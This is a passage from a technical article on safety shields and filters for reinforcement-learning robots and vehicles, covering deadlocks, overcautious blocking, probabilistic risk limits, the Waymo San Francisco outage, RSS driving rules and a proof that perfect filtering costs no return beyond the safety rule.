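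$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The predictive shield uses the same rule to rehearse the next few steps:

1. It checks whether the learned policy would stay safe for the next $N$ steps. If so, the robot follows the policy.
2. If not, the shield copies the $Q$-values of all states that the robot could reach within $N+1$ steps.
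3. It simulates moves from nearby states, replaces every unsafe move with a safe one, and corrects the copied values according to the results.
4. The robot usually takes the action with the highest corrected value and occasionally a random one. A final check replaces the action if it is unsafe.

The original $Q$-values stay unchanged, so an obstacle blocking a route does not corrupt what the robot has learned about that route, which may open later.

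Jin and colleagues trained a robot on grids of 36 or 49 cells and then changed the grids. In one, new obstacles blocked the route the robot had learned, and without a shield it ran into them. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping prevented the collisions, but the robot halted in front of the obstacles and never reached the goal. In the other grid, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The stopping shield did best here because the robot waited at the gate and drove through as soon as it opened.

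| Method | Path length with new obstacles (shortest = 1) | Path length with gate (shortest = 1) | Computing time per step, obstacles / gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when unsafe | never arrives | 1.000 | – / 0.75 s |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | never arrives | 1.073 | – / 0.86 s |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.15 s / 0.94 s |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.76 s / 0.97 s |
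| New training in the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.72 s / 0.73 s |

The figures are averages over six starting cells in each grid. Stopping was the best replacement in one grid and the worst in the other, and the shield's safety guarantee does not distinguish between the two cases. Jin and colleagues note that the stopping shield was lucky that the gate opened before step 7. If the gate had opened later, the robot should have taken the detour.

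Looking one step ahead was enough to get around the obstacles, but the method took about a second per step on a grid of at most 49 cells. It also guarantees the best path only if the robot's model is complete, the horizon is long enough and the obstacles do not move. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half of the 49-cell grid, so a shield that has to avoid all 25 leaves the robot little room.

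### Deadlock under control barrier functions

Control engineers often work with continuous positions and speeds instead of grids. Many of their safety filters use a control barrier function, a function $b(x)$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter limits how fast the system may approach the boundary:

$$\nabla b(x)^{\top} u + \alpha(b(x)) \ge 0$$

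Here $u$ is the velocity of the system, so the first term is the rate at which $b$ changes. The function $\alpha$ (not the learning rate) is zero at the boundary and grows with the distance from it. If the policy proposes a velocity $u_0$, the filter picks the $u$ closest to $u_0$ that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a goal directly behind a round pillar. Let $b$ be its gap to the pillar in metres, and let the filter limit its approach speed to $\alpha(b) = 0.5\,b$ metres per second. The robot may then approach at 1 metre per second when the gap is 2 metres, but only at 0.25 when it is half a metre. The proposed velocity always points straight at the pillar, so the filter only reduces the speed. The robot creeps up to the pillar and stays there, although it could drive around it. If it had started slightly to one side, part of the proposed velocity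 would have pointed past the pillar, and the robot would have moved around it.

Several robots can block each other in the same way. In *MA-SafeDiffuser*, Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) plan paths for groups of robots with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path step by step. Their method is not RL, but it filters each step with barrier functions, and they propose three remedies for the resulting traps and deadlocks.

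One remedy is to relax the safety limits early in planning and tighten them towards the end, so that a draft path can pass through an obstacle. A filter with the full limits checks each move before the robot makes it. Another remedy is to break the symmetry between two robots approaching each other. The rule divides the permitted approach speed between them, and unequal shares, such as 60 and 40 per cent, can let one through a doorway first. In a corridor too narrow for passing, however, unequal shares only change where the robots meet, and one still has to back up.

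The remaining remedy adds a barrier function for progress, which requires the robot to get closer to an intermediate point. If that point is beside the pillar, the robot has to move sideways. This brings back the problem of the empty list, because the safety and progress rules may require incompatible velocities. The safety proof assumes that the robots can satisfy all the hard limits together, or that the planner can relax them temporarily. Ravish and colleagues describe the remedies as practical devices that improve success rates, separate from the proof, so the proof covers collisions but not deadlock.

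### When stopping is not safe

Many fallbacks depend on the assumption that a stopped machine does no harm. Robots in crowds, power grids and driverless taxis challenge this assumption in different ways.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied robots that have to cross a crowd. Once a crowd is complex enough, a conventional planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) names overcautious predictions as one cause. For example, a person who walks at up to 1 metre per second in an unknown direction could be anywhere within 2 metres of their starting point after two seconds. In a corridor 4 metres wide, the planner can therefore treat the whole width as blocked by a single person.

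If a dense crowd were walking towards the robot, the planner would find no gap even if it could predict exactly where each person was heading, because people make room only when they see the robot coming. The planner therefore needs a model of how people and robots cooperate to avoid each other.

The original freezing problem arose in planners that computed paths from predictions, without RL, but RL researchers have worked on it too. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict where a robot is likely to freeze or get in people's way, and steer it around that area. They combined this with a collision-avoidance policy trained by deep RL and report over 80 per cent less freezing than with earlier methods in difficult scenarios. A robot that freezes in a crowd usually does little harm beyond being in the way, so the main loss is that it doesn't finish its task.

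In a power grid, doing nothing can cause a blackout. Suppose three equal lines carry 240 megawatts into a city, 80 each, and each can carry 100 without overheating. If one line fails, the other two carry 120 each. Unless someone intervenes, automatic protection eventually disconnects one of them, and the last line has to carry all 240 and fails. To prevent the blackout, the controller has to reroute the excess 40 megawatts or cut off customers who use that much.

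A shield for this grid cannot use "change nothing" as its fallback. The backward calculation would mark the overloaded grid as dangerous once too little time remained to cut demand, so the shield would block further waiting before that point. Even the least harmful action leaves some people without electricity. This is a constructed example without RL, so it is not evidence of how trained controllers behave in real grids.

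On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation caused a power cut in San Francisco that tested the fallback of a whole fleet of driverless taxis. The outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the taxis, had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car sometimes also asks a human to confirm its decision, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

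The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports 1,593 stoppages, based on data that Waymo submitted to the state regulator. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that these stoppages lasted at least two minutes. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and getting in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

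For a single car on an ordinary day, stopping to ask a human is a sensible fallback. It failed during Waymo's San Francisco outage, when hundreds of requests arrived together. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports about 70 dispatchers on duty at any given time for the whole fleet, and Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 dispatchers can answer 140 a minute. If 200 a minute arrive, 600 are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to ask stands in the road for over four minutes. A shield designed for one car would not detect this problem, because each car's decision to stop looks safe by itself.

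CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the broadcaster that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but that regulation required one. In his view, less human involvement would have been safer. In the Cyprus Mail report, Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, called instead for backup remote operations. Both criticise a fallback that depended on a service the same emergency could overload or cut off.

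A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also describes deadlocks in which robotaxis blocked each other and some had to move before others could. Remote assistance that treats each car separately may not find the right order. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also announced software updates that give the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

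Waymo's account does not mention RL, so the incident is evidence about fallbacks in a large fleet, not about learned policies, although a shielded policy with the same fallback would face the same queue. An update for power cuts also does little for other emergencies. In November 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company had paused its service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

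## Blocking too much and the choice of a risk limit

A shield that forbids harmless actions should be made less restrictive. For example, a delivery robot that may not overtake anyone and must crawl past every open door will arrive late even when nobody is in danger. Waymo planned a similar correction with an update meant to make its cars hesitate less at dark intersections.

The shield of such a robot lacks permissiveness, since it allows only part of the safe behaviour. This can happen when builders draw the boundary of the safe set in the wrong place. Even with a correct boundary, the shield can block nearly everything if builders require a level of safety that few actions meet.

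### The perfect filter and its two possible errors

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a filter that makes no mistakes about the boundary. Let $A_{safe}(s)$ contain the actions after which the system is certain to remain in the largest safe set. A perfect filter $\phi$ receives the state and the proposed action, returns the action to execute, and meets two conditions in every state of that set:

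$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{safe}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in A_{safe}(s)$$

The first condition ensures that the robot executes a safe action whatever the policy proposes. The second ensures that the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged. The filter therefore changes an action if and only if that action could take the system out of the largest safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues meant the second condition when they asked for "minimum interference".

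Using the largest safe set matters because a smaller one can restrict the robot more than safety requires. In the corridor with the staircase, a robot that never exceeds speed 1 can avoid the stairs forever. A filter that allows only these slow states prevents every fall, but it also keeps the robot slow through a hundred metres of empty corridor.

An imperfect filter can block a safe action or let an unsafe one through. For example, suppose the robot is moving at speed 3 with 8 free cells ahead. One team of engineers adds a safety margin of 3 cells to the stopping distance, which can make the filter block safe actions. Another team believes that the brakes cut the speed by 2 per step when they cut it by only 1, which can make the filter let unsafe actions through.

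| Action | Truly safe? | Perfect filter | Margin of 3 cells | Brakes overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | no | blocks | blocks | allows (wrong) |
| Hold | yes | allows | blocks (wrong) | allows |
| Brake | yes | allows | allows | allows |

The filter with the margin leaves one of the two safe actions open, so its permissiveness in this state is 50 per cent. The filter with the overestimated brakes leaves both open and scores 100 per cent, even though it lets the robot go down the stairs. Permissiveness measures how many safe actions a filter leaves open but not whether it also allows unsafe ones, so a filter that allows everything gets a perfect score.

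A wrongly allowed action is also easier to notice than a wrongly blocked one, because it can cause a crash, which people will investigate. When a safe action is blocked, the robot arrives a little later, and no record shows that the faster action would have been harmless. Engineers who learn only from accidents will therefore keep adding safety margins.

Nobody can build a perfect filter for most real machines. According to Oh and colleagues, calculating the safe set exactly does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions, and the simulated car in their experiments observes more than 40. They built two approximations. The first, which uses a neural network to estimate whether a state is safe, let some violations through during training, though fewer than the two unfiltered methods they compared it with.

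The second simulates the proposed action and then a fallback policy for a fixed number of steps, and allows the action only if the simulated car reaches a known safe state, such as standing still, within that time. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. But this type of filter can block too much if the simulation is short. In the corridor, a robot at speed 4 needs four steps of braking to stop. If the filter simulates only three, the robot may never reach speed 4, however long the corridor is.

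### Few interventions do not prove a permissive shield

A shield's intervention rate is easy to record, but it depends on the policy as much as on the shield, so it is an unreliable measure of permissiveness. A robot that always drives at walking pace will rarely trigger even the filter with the 3-cell margin.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ran the same shields with different policies. Their "greedy" policy pursues the reward and disregards safety, while their "timid" policy was trained with rewards that favour safe choices. In the larger of two drone-delivery tasks, a shield that tolerates no risk allowed 16.0 per cent of the greedy policy's choices and 98.7 per cent of the timid policy's. The intervention rates were therefore 84.0 and 1.3 per cent, although the shield was equally permissive in both cases.

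Training under a shield can hide the difference further. A policy that has learned to avoid overrides stays away from everything the shield blocks, including safe actions blocked by mistake. The log then shows almost no interventions, even though the robot still takes an unnecessarily long route.

A fairer test compares the shield with the true safe set in a model small enough to calculate that set exactly. If that is impossible, engineers can run several policies they know to be safe, including fast ones, and count how often the shield overrides them, since each override is a wrong block. They can also run two shields with the same policy. This at least shows which shield interferes less with that policy.

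### From the worst case to a risk limit

A worst-case shield blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm. Heck and colleagues point out that such a shield can be as permissive as its requirement allows and still block most actions. On a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a pit, their shield allowed 2 per cent of the greedy policy's choices. The requirement causes this, because nearly every step on a slippery floor carries some chance of a fall.

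Probabilistic shields tolerate a small chance of harm. As described earlier, they compare the risk of each action with a limit. To find the risk, an algorithm calculates the smallest achievable probability $x_h(s)$ of reaching a bad state from $s$ within $h$ steps. It starts with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others at $h = 0$, and then works upwards:

$$x_h(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; x_{h-1}(s')$$

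Bad states keep the value 1 throughout. If the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone into the wall of a building as it flies north, and the drone is out of danger afterwards, flying north has a risk of 0.05. Flying east, into the building, has a risk of 1. Under a worst-case shield, no action is acceptable here, but a shield with a limit of 0.05 lets the drone fly north.

The number of steps $h$, called the horizon, is also a choice. If a motor fails with a probability of 0.1 per cent per step, the chance of a failure is about 2 per cent over 20 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000, and a failure is certain over an infinite run. With an unlimited horizon, a probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as a worst-case one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes a finite horizon, such as the duration of the mission, the expected battery life or the time an emergency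 procedure takes.

The same article reports an experiment on the effect of the limit. A drone has to deliver a package across a grid with buildings. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5 per cent probability of pushing the drone that way. The shields had a lookahead of 20 steps and used limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. For comparison, another drone learned without a shield.

| Shield | Route learned |
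|---|---|
| None | the shortest, through the narrowest gap and close to the walls |
| Limit 0.05 or 0.03 | between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls |
| Limit 0 | the longest, all the way around the building |

The drone earned less reward with a limit of zero because it took the detour. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it learned faster and earned more than with the zero limit. It also earned more than with no shield. Violations during training became rarer as the limit fell.

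The gust probabilities help explain why such a small tolerance opened the passage. One gust has a probability of 0.05, so a limit of 0.03 rules out any move that a single gust could turn into a crash. A crash that takes two gusts in a row has a probability of only 0.0025, so staying one cell farther from the wall can be enough. The zero limit blocks a move that could lead to a crash only after a long series of gusts, just as it blocks one that is certain to crash.

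The experiment shows that a zero risk limit can substantially reduce performance, but it used only one grid and a wind model that the designers knew exactly. It also doesn't establish whether 0.03 was an acceptable risk, which depends on what the number limits.

### Three readings of one limit

Example 4 of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that a shield can apply a risk limit of 10 per cent in three ways, even though the limit seems to mean simply that at most one run in ten ends badly. In the example, a system chooses between actions A and B at each of four steps, and the probability of reaching a bad state within these steps should not exceed 0.1. Any policy that takes B at most once meets this requirement. After completing its first step, the system proposes B, and the shield must either allow or block it.

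Under the first option, the shield allows B because the system can still meet the requirement by taking A from then on. Under the second, the shield allows B only if the system did not take B in the first step. Under the third, the shield never allows B.

To see the consequences, let B carry a 10 per cent risk each time and A none:

| Reading | How often the system may take B | Highest possible risk over four steps |
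|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge each decision by itself | four times | 34% |
| 2. Count the risks already taken | once | 10% |
| 3. Forbid B | never | 0% |

The article adopts the first reading and acknowledges its drawback. The shield allows B at every step because one more B would be acceptable if the system behaved safely afterwards. A policy can therefore pass the shield's check every time and still break the requirement.

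The argument for this reading is that a risk that caused no harm is over. A robot that has crossed a busy lobby without a collision is in no more danger than one that took the side corridor, so it seems odd to restrict its next decision because of the lobby. The second reading does this, and policies based on it also tend to be conservative and hard to compute. But the person who approves the robot does so before anyone knows which risks will cause harm, and cares about the chance that something goes wrong during the whole trip.

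The third reading avoids the difficulty in this example because A is always available and safe. In other cases, it can leave the system with no permitted action, even though safe policies exist.

A limit per decision can add up quickly. If a robot takes an independent 3 per cent risk at each of 20 steps, the probability of at least one accident is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

So a limit of 3 per cent per decision can allow an accident on almost every second trip. Most policies will cause far fewer accidents than this, because most steps carry hardly any risk, but the shield does not ensure it. Pranger and Könighofer trained policies for a robot on slippery tiles beside lava, where it slipped with a probability of 0.1. Shields with limits of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the robot at a distance from the lava, but a few accidents still occurred during training.

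The operator's chosen risk limit also stops applying when no action meets it. Even the least risky fallback may then carry a risk well above that limit.

### Limiting the risk of a whole run

The simplest way to bound the total is to divide it up beforehand. *RECREG* (2026), a shielding method with a backup policy for recovery, proves that the risk of the whole run stays within a limit $\epsilon$ if the allowances $\epsilon_t$ for the individual steps satisfy

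$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \epsilon_t \le \epsilon$$

and the backup policy would keep the risk within $\epsilon$ from the start. The proof rests on the fact that the probability of at least one accident is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. For a trip of 20 steps and a total limit of 3 per cent, each step could receive 0.15 per cent. An endless run needs shrinking allowances, for example 1.5 per cent for the first step, 0.75 for the second, and so on.

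An even split wastes much of the total risk limit. A robot may need 2 per cent risk at one busy crossing and none elsewhere, but the split allows it only 0.15 per cent there and stops it from crossing.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lets the policy distribute the allowance itself. Each state carries a number $q$, the highest probability of harm that the policy may still incur. When the policy chooses an action, it also assigns an allowance $q(s')$ to every state that might follow, subject to two rules:

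$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge \text{the smallest achievable risk from } s'$$

Suppose the robot has a risk allowance of 5 per cent left and is about to enter a lobby that is crowded half of the time. It can assign 10 per cent to the crowded case and nothing to the empty one, since the average is still 5. The total probability of harm then stays within the original limit, both in training and in use. The best policy under such a shield is also the best among all policies that respect the limit, if the algorithm knows the smallest achievable risks exactly. *ProSh* extends the idea to learners without a known model, but its allowance is an expected discounted cost. Later collisions count for less in that cost, so an operator can no longer use it to tell how often accidents happen.

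These methods require access to the policy's plans. Heck and colleagues studied shields that observe only the current run. At a risk limit of zero, such a shield can be both safe and fully permissive, meaning that it makes every policy safe and never interferes with one that already was. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they constructed a five-state task and proved that no such shield can be both in that task.

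The office building example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Each morning a dispatcher sends the robot to the north or south wing with equal probability. Each wing has a shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of a collision and a detour with no risk. The chance of a collision over the whole task is limited to 5 per cent.

| The policy takes the shortcut | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
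| only in the north wing | 5% | yes |
| only in the south wing | 5% | yes |
| in both wings | 10% | no |

The robot is now in the north wing and proposes the shortcut. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with the first policy, which is within the limit. If the shield allows the shortcut, it has to block the one in the south wing to remain safe, and that interferes with the second policy. The right decision depends on what the robot would have done had it gone to the south wing.

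A shield can assume the best or the worst about that other wing. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, shields that assumed the worst were overly conservative, while those that assumed the best let the risk exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues therefore developed shields that allow as much as possible without becoming unsafe. Such a shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, records what the policy proposes in each run, and permits a recorded proposal in later runs if the total risk stays within the limit. In the office, it would reserve the whole 5 per cent for one of the wings.

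Each cell in the following table gives the share of the greedy policy's choices that the shield allowed, followed by the resulting probability of failure. The values in the last column are estimates from simulation.

| Task and limit | Worst-case shield | Limit per decision | Shield that learns from proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 77.1% / 0% | 100% / 47.9% | 79.0% / 1.0% |
| Smaller drone task, 5% | 20.7% / 0% | 21.1% / 0.1% | 25.4% / 4.9% |
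| Smaller drone task, 20% | 20.7% / 0% | 100% / 24.0% | 53.8% / 16.0% |

In the power-management task, the shield with a limit per decision never intervened, and the policy failed as often as it had without a shield. In the drone task, the same type of shield was nearly as strict as the worst-case one at the lower setting and did nothing at the higher one, so an operator who adjusts the limit has little control over how strict the shield is between those extremes. The learning shield stayed within the limit each time, but at a limit of 5 per cent it allowed only about 5 percentage points more freedom than a shield that accepts no risk, so accepting risk does not always make a robot much more useful.

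### What a detour costs

A limit of 1 per cent is neither strict nor lax until someone compares the harm with the cost of avoiding it. Let a delivery earn 100 points and each step cost 1. The short route takes 10 steps and carries a 2 per cent chance of a collision, which ends the trip without a delivery. The long route takes 20 steps and has no risk. If a collision can happen only at the end of the short route, so that the robot always pays for all 10 steps, the expected values before counting any damage are

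$$0.98 \times 100 - 10 = 88 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100 - 20 = 80$$

Before collision damage, the short route is worth 8 points more than the long one. A collision that does $C$ points of damage lowers the short route's value by $0.02\,C$, so the long route is better only if $C$ exceeds 400.

Turning the calculation around gives the risk at which the shortcut stops being worthwhile. With a collision probability $p$, the short route is at least as good as the long one as long as

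$$p \le \frac{10}{100 + C}$$

| Damage per collision | Value of the short route at 2% risk | Value of the long route | Highest worthwhile risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 80 | 10% |
| 100 | 86 | 80 | 5% |
| 400 | 80 | 80 | 2% |
| 10,000 | −112 | 80 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −19,912 | 80 | 0.001% |

If the worst outcome is a dented wastepaper basket, with damage of 100 points, a limit of 1 per cent for the whole trip forces the robot to take the long route, which loses 6 points per delivery. If the robot might injure someone, with damage of 10,000 points, a limit of 3 per cent permits a route that is 192 points worse. The same limit cannot suit both collisions, so a shield needs a separate limit for each kind of harm.

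The effect of the limit also depends on whether it applies to the whole trip or to each decision. The 2 per cent risk might consist of about 0.2 per cent at each of the 10 steps, with a safe way out of the lobby at any point. A shield with a limit of 1 per cent per decision would then approve every step of a route whose total risk is twice that limit.

### Driving rules that are sound and useful

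Carmakers face the same problem in traffic, where an overcautious car also holds up everyone behind it. In 2017 Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are meant to keep a car from causing an accident, by any reasonable standard of blame, while still letting it drive at a normal pace among people.

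Lane changes show why the second demand is needed. A rule could allow a car to change lanes only if no other driver would have to adjust. This would be safe, but in dense traffic the car would wait indefinitely.

The RSS rule for following another car shows how assumptions determine permissiveness. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond and may accelerate by up to $a$ in that time. It then brakes with at least $b_{min}$, while the front car brakes with at most $b_{max}$. The smallest safe distance is

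$$d = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2\,b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of half a second, $a = 2$, $b_{min} = 4$ and $b_{max} = 8$ metres per second squared, the distance comes to about 40 metres. A stricter rule could assume that the front car might stop dead at any moment. The last term would then disappear, and the distance would rise to about 65 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into such a gap, and the car would have to fall back each time.

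The trade-off is that Mobileye's RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a collision. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot prevent the cars beside it from steering into it. And if the front car stops instantly, for instance after hitting a fallen tree, a gap of 40 metres may not be enough to avoid a crash. RSS is still a worst-case model, but its worst case covers only what other road users can reasonably be expected to do.

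### Harm that should not have a price

The two-route calculation treats an injury as an expense, which many people reject. Oh and colleagues argue that some failures are categorically unacceptable and must have a probability of exactly zero. In their view, only limiting the expected cost conflicts with the idea of an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system must never fail in certain ways.

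The objection is stronger for a large fleet. At a damage of 1,000,000 points, the table still lists a risk of 1 in 100,000 per trip as acceptable to save 10 steps. At that risk, a company whose robots make 10,000 trips a day would expect an injury about every ten days. The company and its customers benefit from the time saved, but the injured person may be a visitor who ordered nothing and never agreed to the risk.

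Such small risks are also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 trips in a row without an accident. Until then, their estimate comes from a model, and a slightly wrong assumption about people in doorways could make it ten times too low. A rule that forbids the shortcut does not depend on this estimate.

A zero limit works only if the safe set is not empty. Oh and colleagues assume that the system starts in such a set and that the disturbances have known bounds. Their simulated car could always stop safely, but a robotaxi in front of a fire engine cannot. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that shares the air with others. If the others may behave highly irregularly, the drone cannot rule out a collision, so a zero limit keeps it on the ground.

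Engineers can restore the guarantee by narrowing the model, for example by assuming that nobody steps out of a doorway faster than 2 metres per second. The risk within the model is then zero, but the model excludes a child running out at 4 metres per second, so choosing the 2 metre per second limit means accepting the risk of such a case without stating its probability.

This does not refute the case against trading. A published bound on walking speed is easier to check and dispute than a penalty assigned to an injury, and a shield can enforce it on every trip. Engineers can also apply the zero limit only to harm to people and assign a penalty to scratched door frames. But a robot that has to allow for a running child at every doorway will go through all of them very slowly, and someone has to decide whether that speed is slow enough to protect the child and still fast enough to do the job.

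## Performance and learning under a shield

A robot that has to allow for a running child at every doorway is slower than one that ignores children. The rule causes this slowdown, and a robot that followed the rule without a shield would be just as slow. Researchers disagree about whether blocking actions reduces performance more than the rule alone does.

Many people in the field believe that it does, according to Oh and colleagues, who argue that the belief is mistaken. It helps to divide the loss into parts. Let $J^*$ be the highest expected return that any policy can reach, $J_{safe}$ the highest that a safe policy can reach, and $J_{shield}$ the highest that a policy can reach behind a particular shield. If training produces a policy with the return $J_{learned}$, then

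$$J^* - J_{learned} = \underbrace{(J^* - J_{safe})}_{\text{rule}} + \underbrace{(J_{safe} - J_{shield})}_{\text{shield}} + \underbrace{(J_{shield} - J_{learned})}_{\text{training}}$$

The delivery robot can cross a busy lobby in 10 steps or drive around it in 20. Suppose its shield has such wide margins that the detour takes 26 steps, and the trained policy wastes another 4.

| Policy | Expected return before collision damage | Additional loss |
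|---|---|---|
| Best policy of any kind, through the lobby | 88 | – |
| Best safe policy, around the lobby | 80 | 8, from the rule |
| Best policy behind this shield | 74 | 6, from the shield |
| Policy after training | 70 | 4, from training |

Only the loss from the rule is unavoidable. A robot that trains without a shield also has a training loss, which may be larger, so the shielded robot can earn a higher return even though its best possible return is lower.

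### Why a perfect filter costs nothing extra

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. The policy may propose any action $a$, and the world responds to the action $\phi(s,a)$ that the filter passes on:

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a))$$

For the learner, the filter is part of the environment. Near the stairs, a command to speed up makes the robot brake, just as a wet floor makes it slide. The learner doesn't need a description of the filter or an extra reward for avoiding overrides.

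This filtered world is again an MDP. For a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone, Oh and colleagues prove three claims:

- The robot stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered world.
- If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered world, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

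The proof of the last claim compares two equations for $V(s)$, the highest expected return from state $s$. If the robot may use only safe actions,

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{safe}(s)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

In the filtered world, the maximum runs over all proposals, and $\phi(s,a)$ replaces $a$ inside the brackets. A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the robot can take any safe action by proposing it. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of safe actions. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, an equation of this kind has only one solution, so the two best returns are equal.

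In the corridor with the staircase, the robot at speed 3 with 8 free cells can propose speeding up, holding or braking. The filter replaces speeding up with braking, so the robot either holds or brakes, the only two safe actions.

### Where the premises can fail

If the filter is too strict, the two lists differ. Suppose the robot has to travel 100 cells to the end of the corridor, with a top speed of 4. Behind a perfect filter, it can speed up, hold speed 4 for most of the way and brake at the end, which takes 28 steps. Behind a filter that allows only speed 1, it takes 100 steps. If the delivery earns 100 points and each step subtracts 1, the best returns are 72 and 0. The learner still converges behind the slow filter, but to a return of 0.

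The theorem doesn't quantify how much return a slightly wrong filter loses, and every filter for a complicated machine is slightly wrong. *Turning Safety into Competence* lists guarantees under imperfect filters as an open question for competing robots.

The environment must also stay the same. If a wall moves, the old policy may no longer be best, and the old filter may no longer be safe. The same premise rules out a filter that changes during training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives convergence from the same argument and requires a fixed shield, yet it also suggests relaxing the risk limit as the learner improves. The convergence guarantee then doesn't hold until the limit stops changing. The shields by Heck and colleagues that learn from a policy's proposals have the same drawback.

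Every training run must start in the safe set, because a robot that starts outside it, such as at speed 4 with 5 free cells, goes over the edge no matter what its filter does.

Finally, the theorem describes the result of enough training but does not specify how much is enough. Algorithms with a convergence proof typically have to try the relevant actions repeatedly in every state, and they must still be able to do so with the filter in place. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

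Even if every premise holds, the robot performs only as well as the best safe policy. When Oh and colleagues write that filtering does not degrade performance, they mean that it causes no loss beyond what the safety rule itself causes.

### A simulated car behind two filters

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe RL. In Goal, a car has to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, the car earns more reward the faster it drives and the closer it stays to a circle inside the wall. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

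The car learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common deep RL algorithm, behind one of the two filters from the previous section. One filter simulates the proposed action and a fallback before allowing the action, and the other uses a neural network's estimate of safety. For comparison, a third setup used SAC without a filter and ended the run at any violation, and a fourth used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

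| Method | Violations in training | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, simulating filter | none | at least as high as without a filter | highest |
| SAC, estimating filter | some, but fewer than without a filter | nearly the same as with the simulating filter | about as high as without a filter |
| SAC, no filter | many | high | lower than with the simulating filter |
| CPO | many | much lower at first, level after longer training | very low at first, then level with unfiltered SAC |

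A safe policy cannot have a higher return than the best policy overall. The car with the simulating filter had a higher return in Circle than the unfiltered car, so the unfiltered car had not found its best policy. Oh and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A car that tries to drive faster around the circle often hits the wall, and the filter prevents these attempts, so the car spends more of its practice on useful driving. The filter sped up learning less in Goal, where many starting points have a clear path.

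These results support the theorem, but the tasks are an easy test of it. The circle lies inside the wall, so the rule that keeps the car safe probably reduces its performance little, if at all.

The comparison also leaves out the safety networks' training, which took 2 million steps before the task training began. That is 20 times the task training in Goal and 13 times that in Circle. The violation counts cover only the task training. Engineers can reuse a filter for other tasks as long as the machine and the forbidden states stay the same, so the number of safety training steps per task falls with each reuse.

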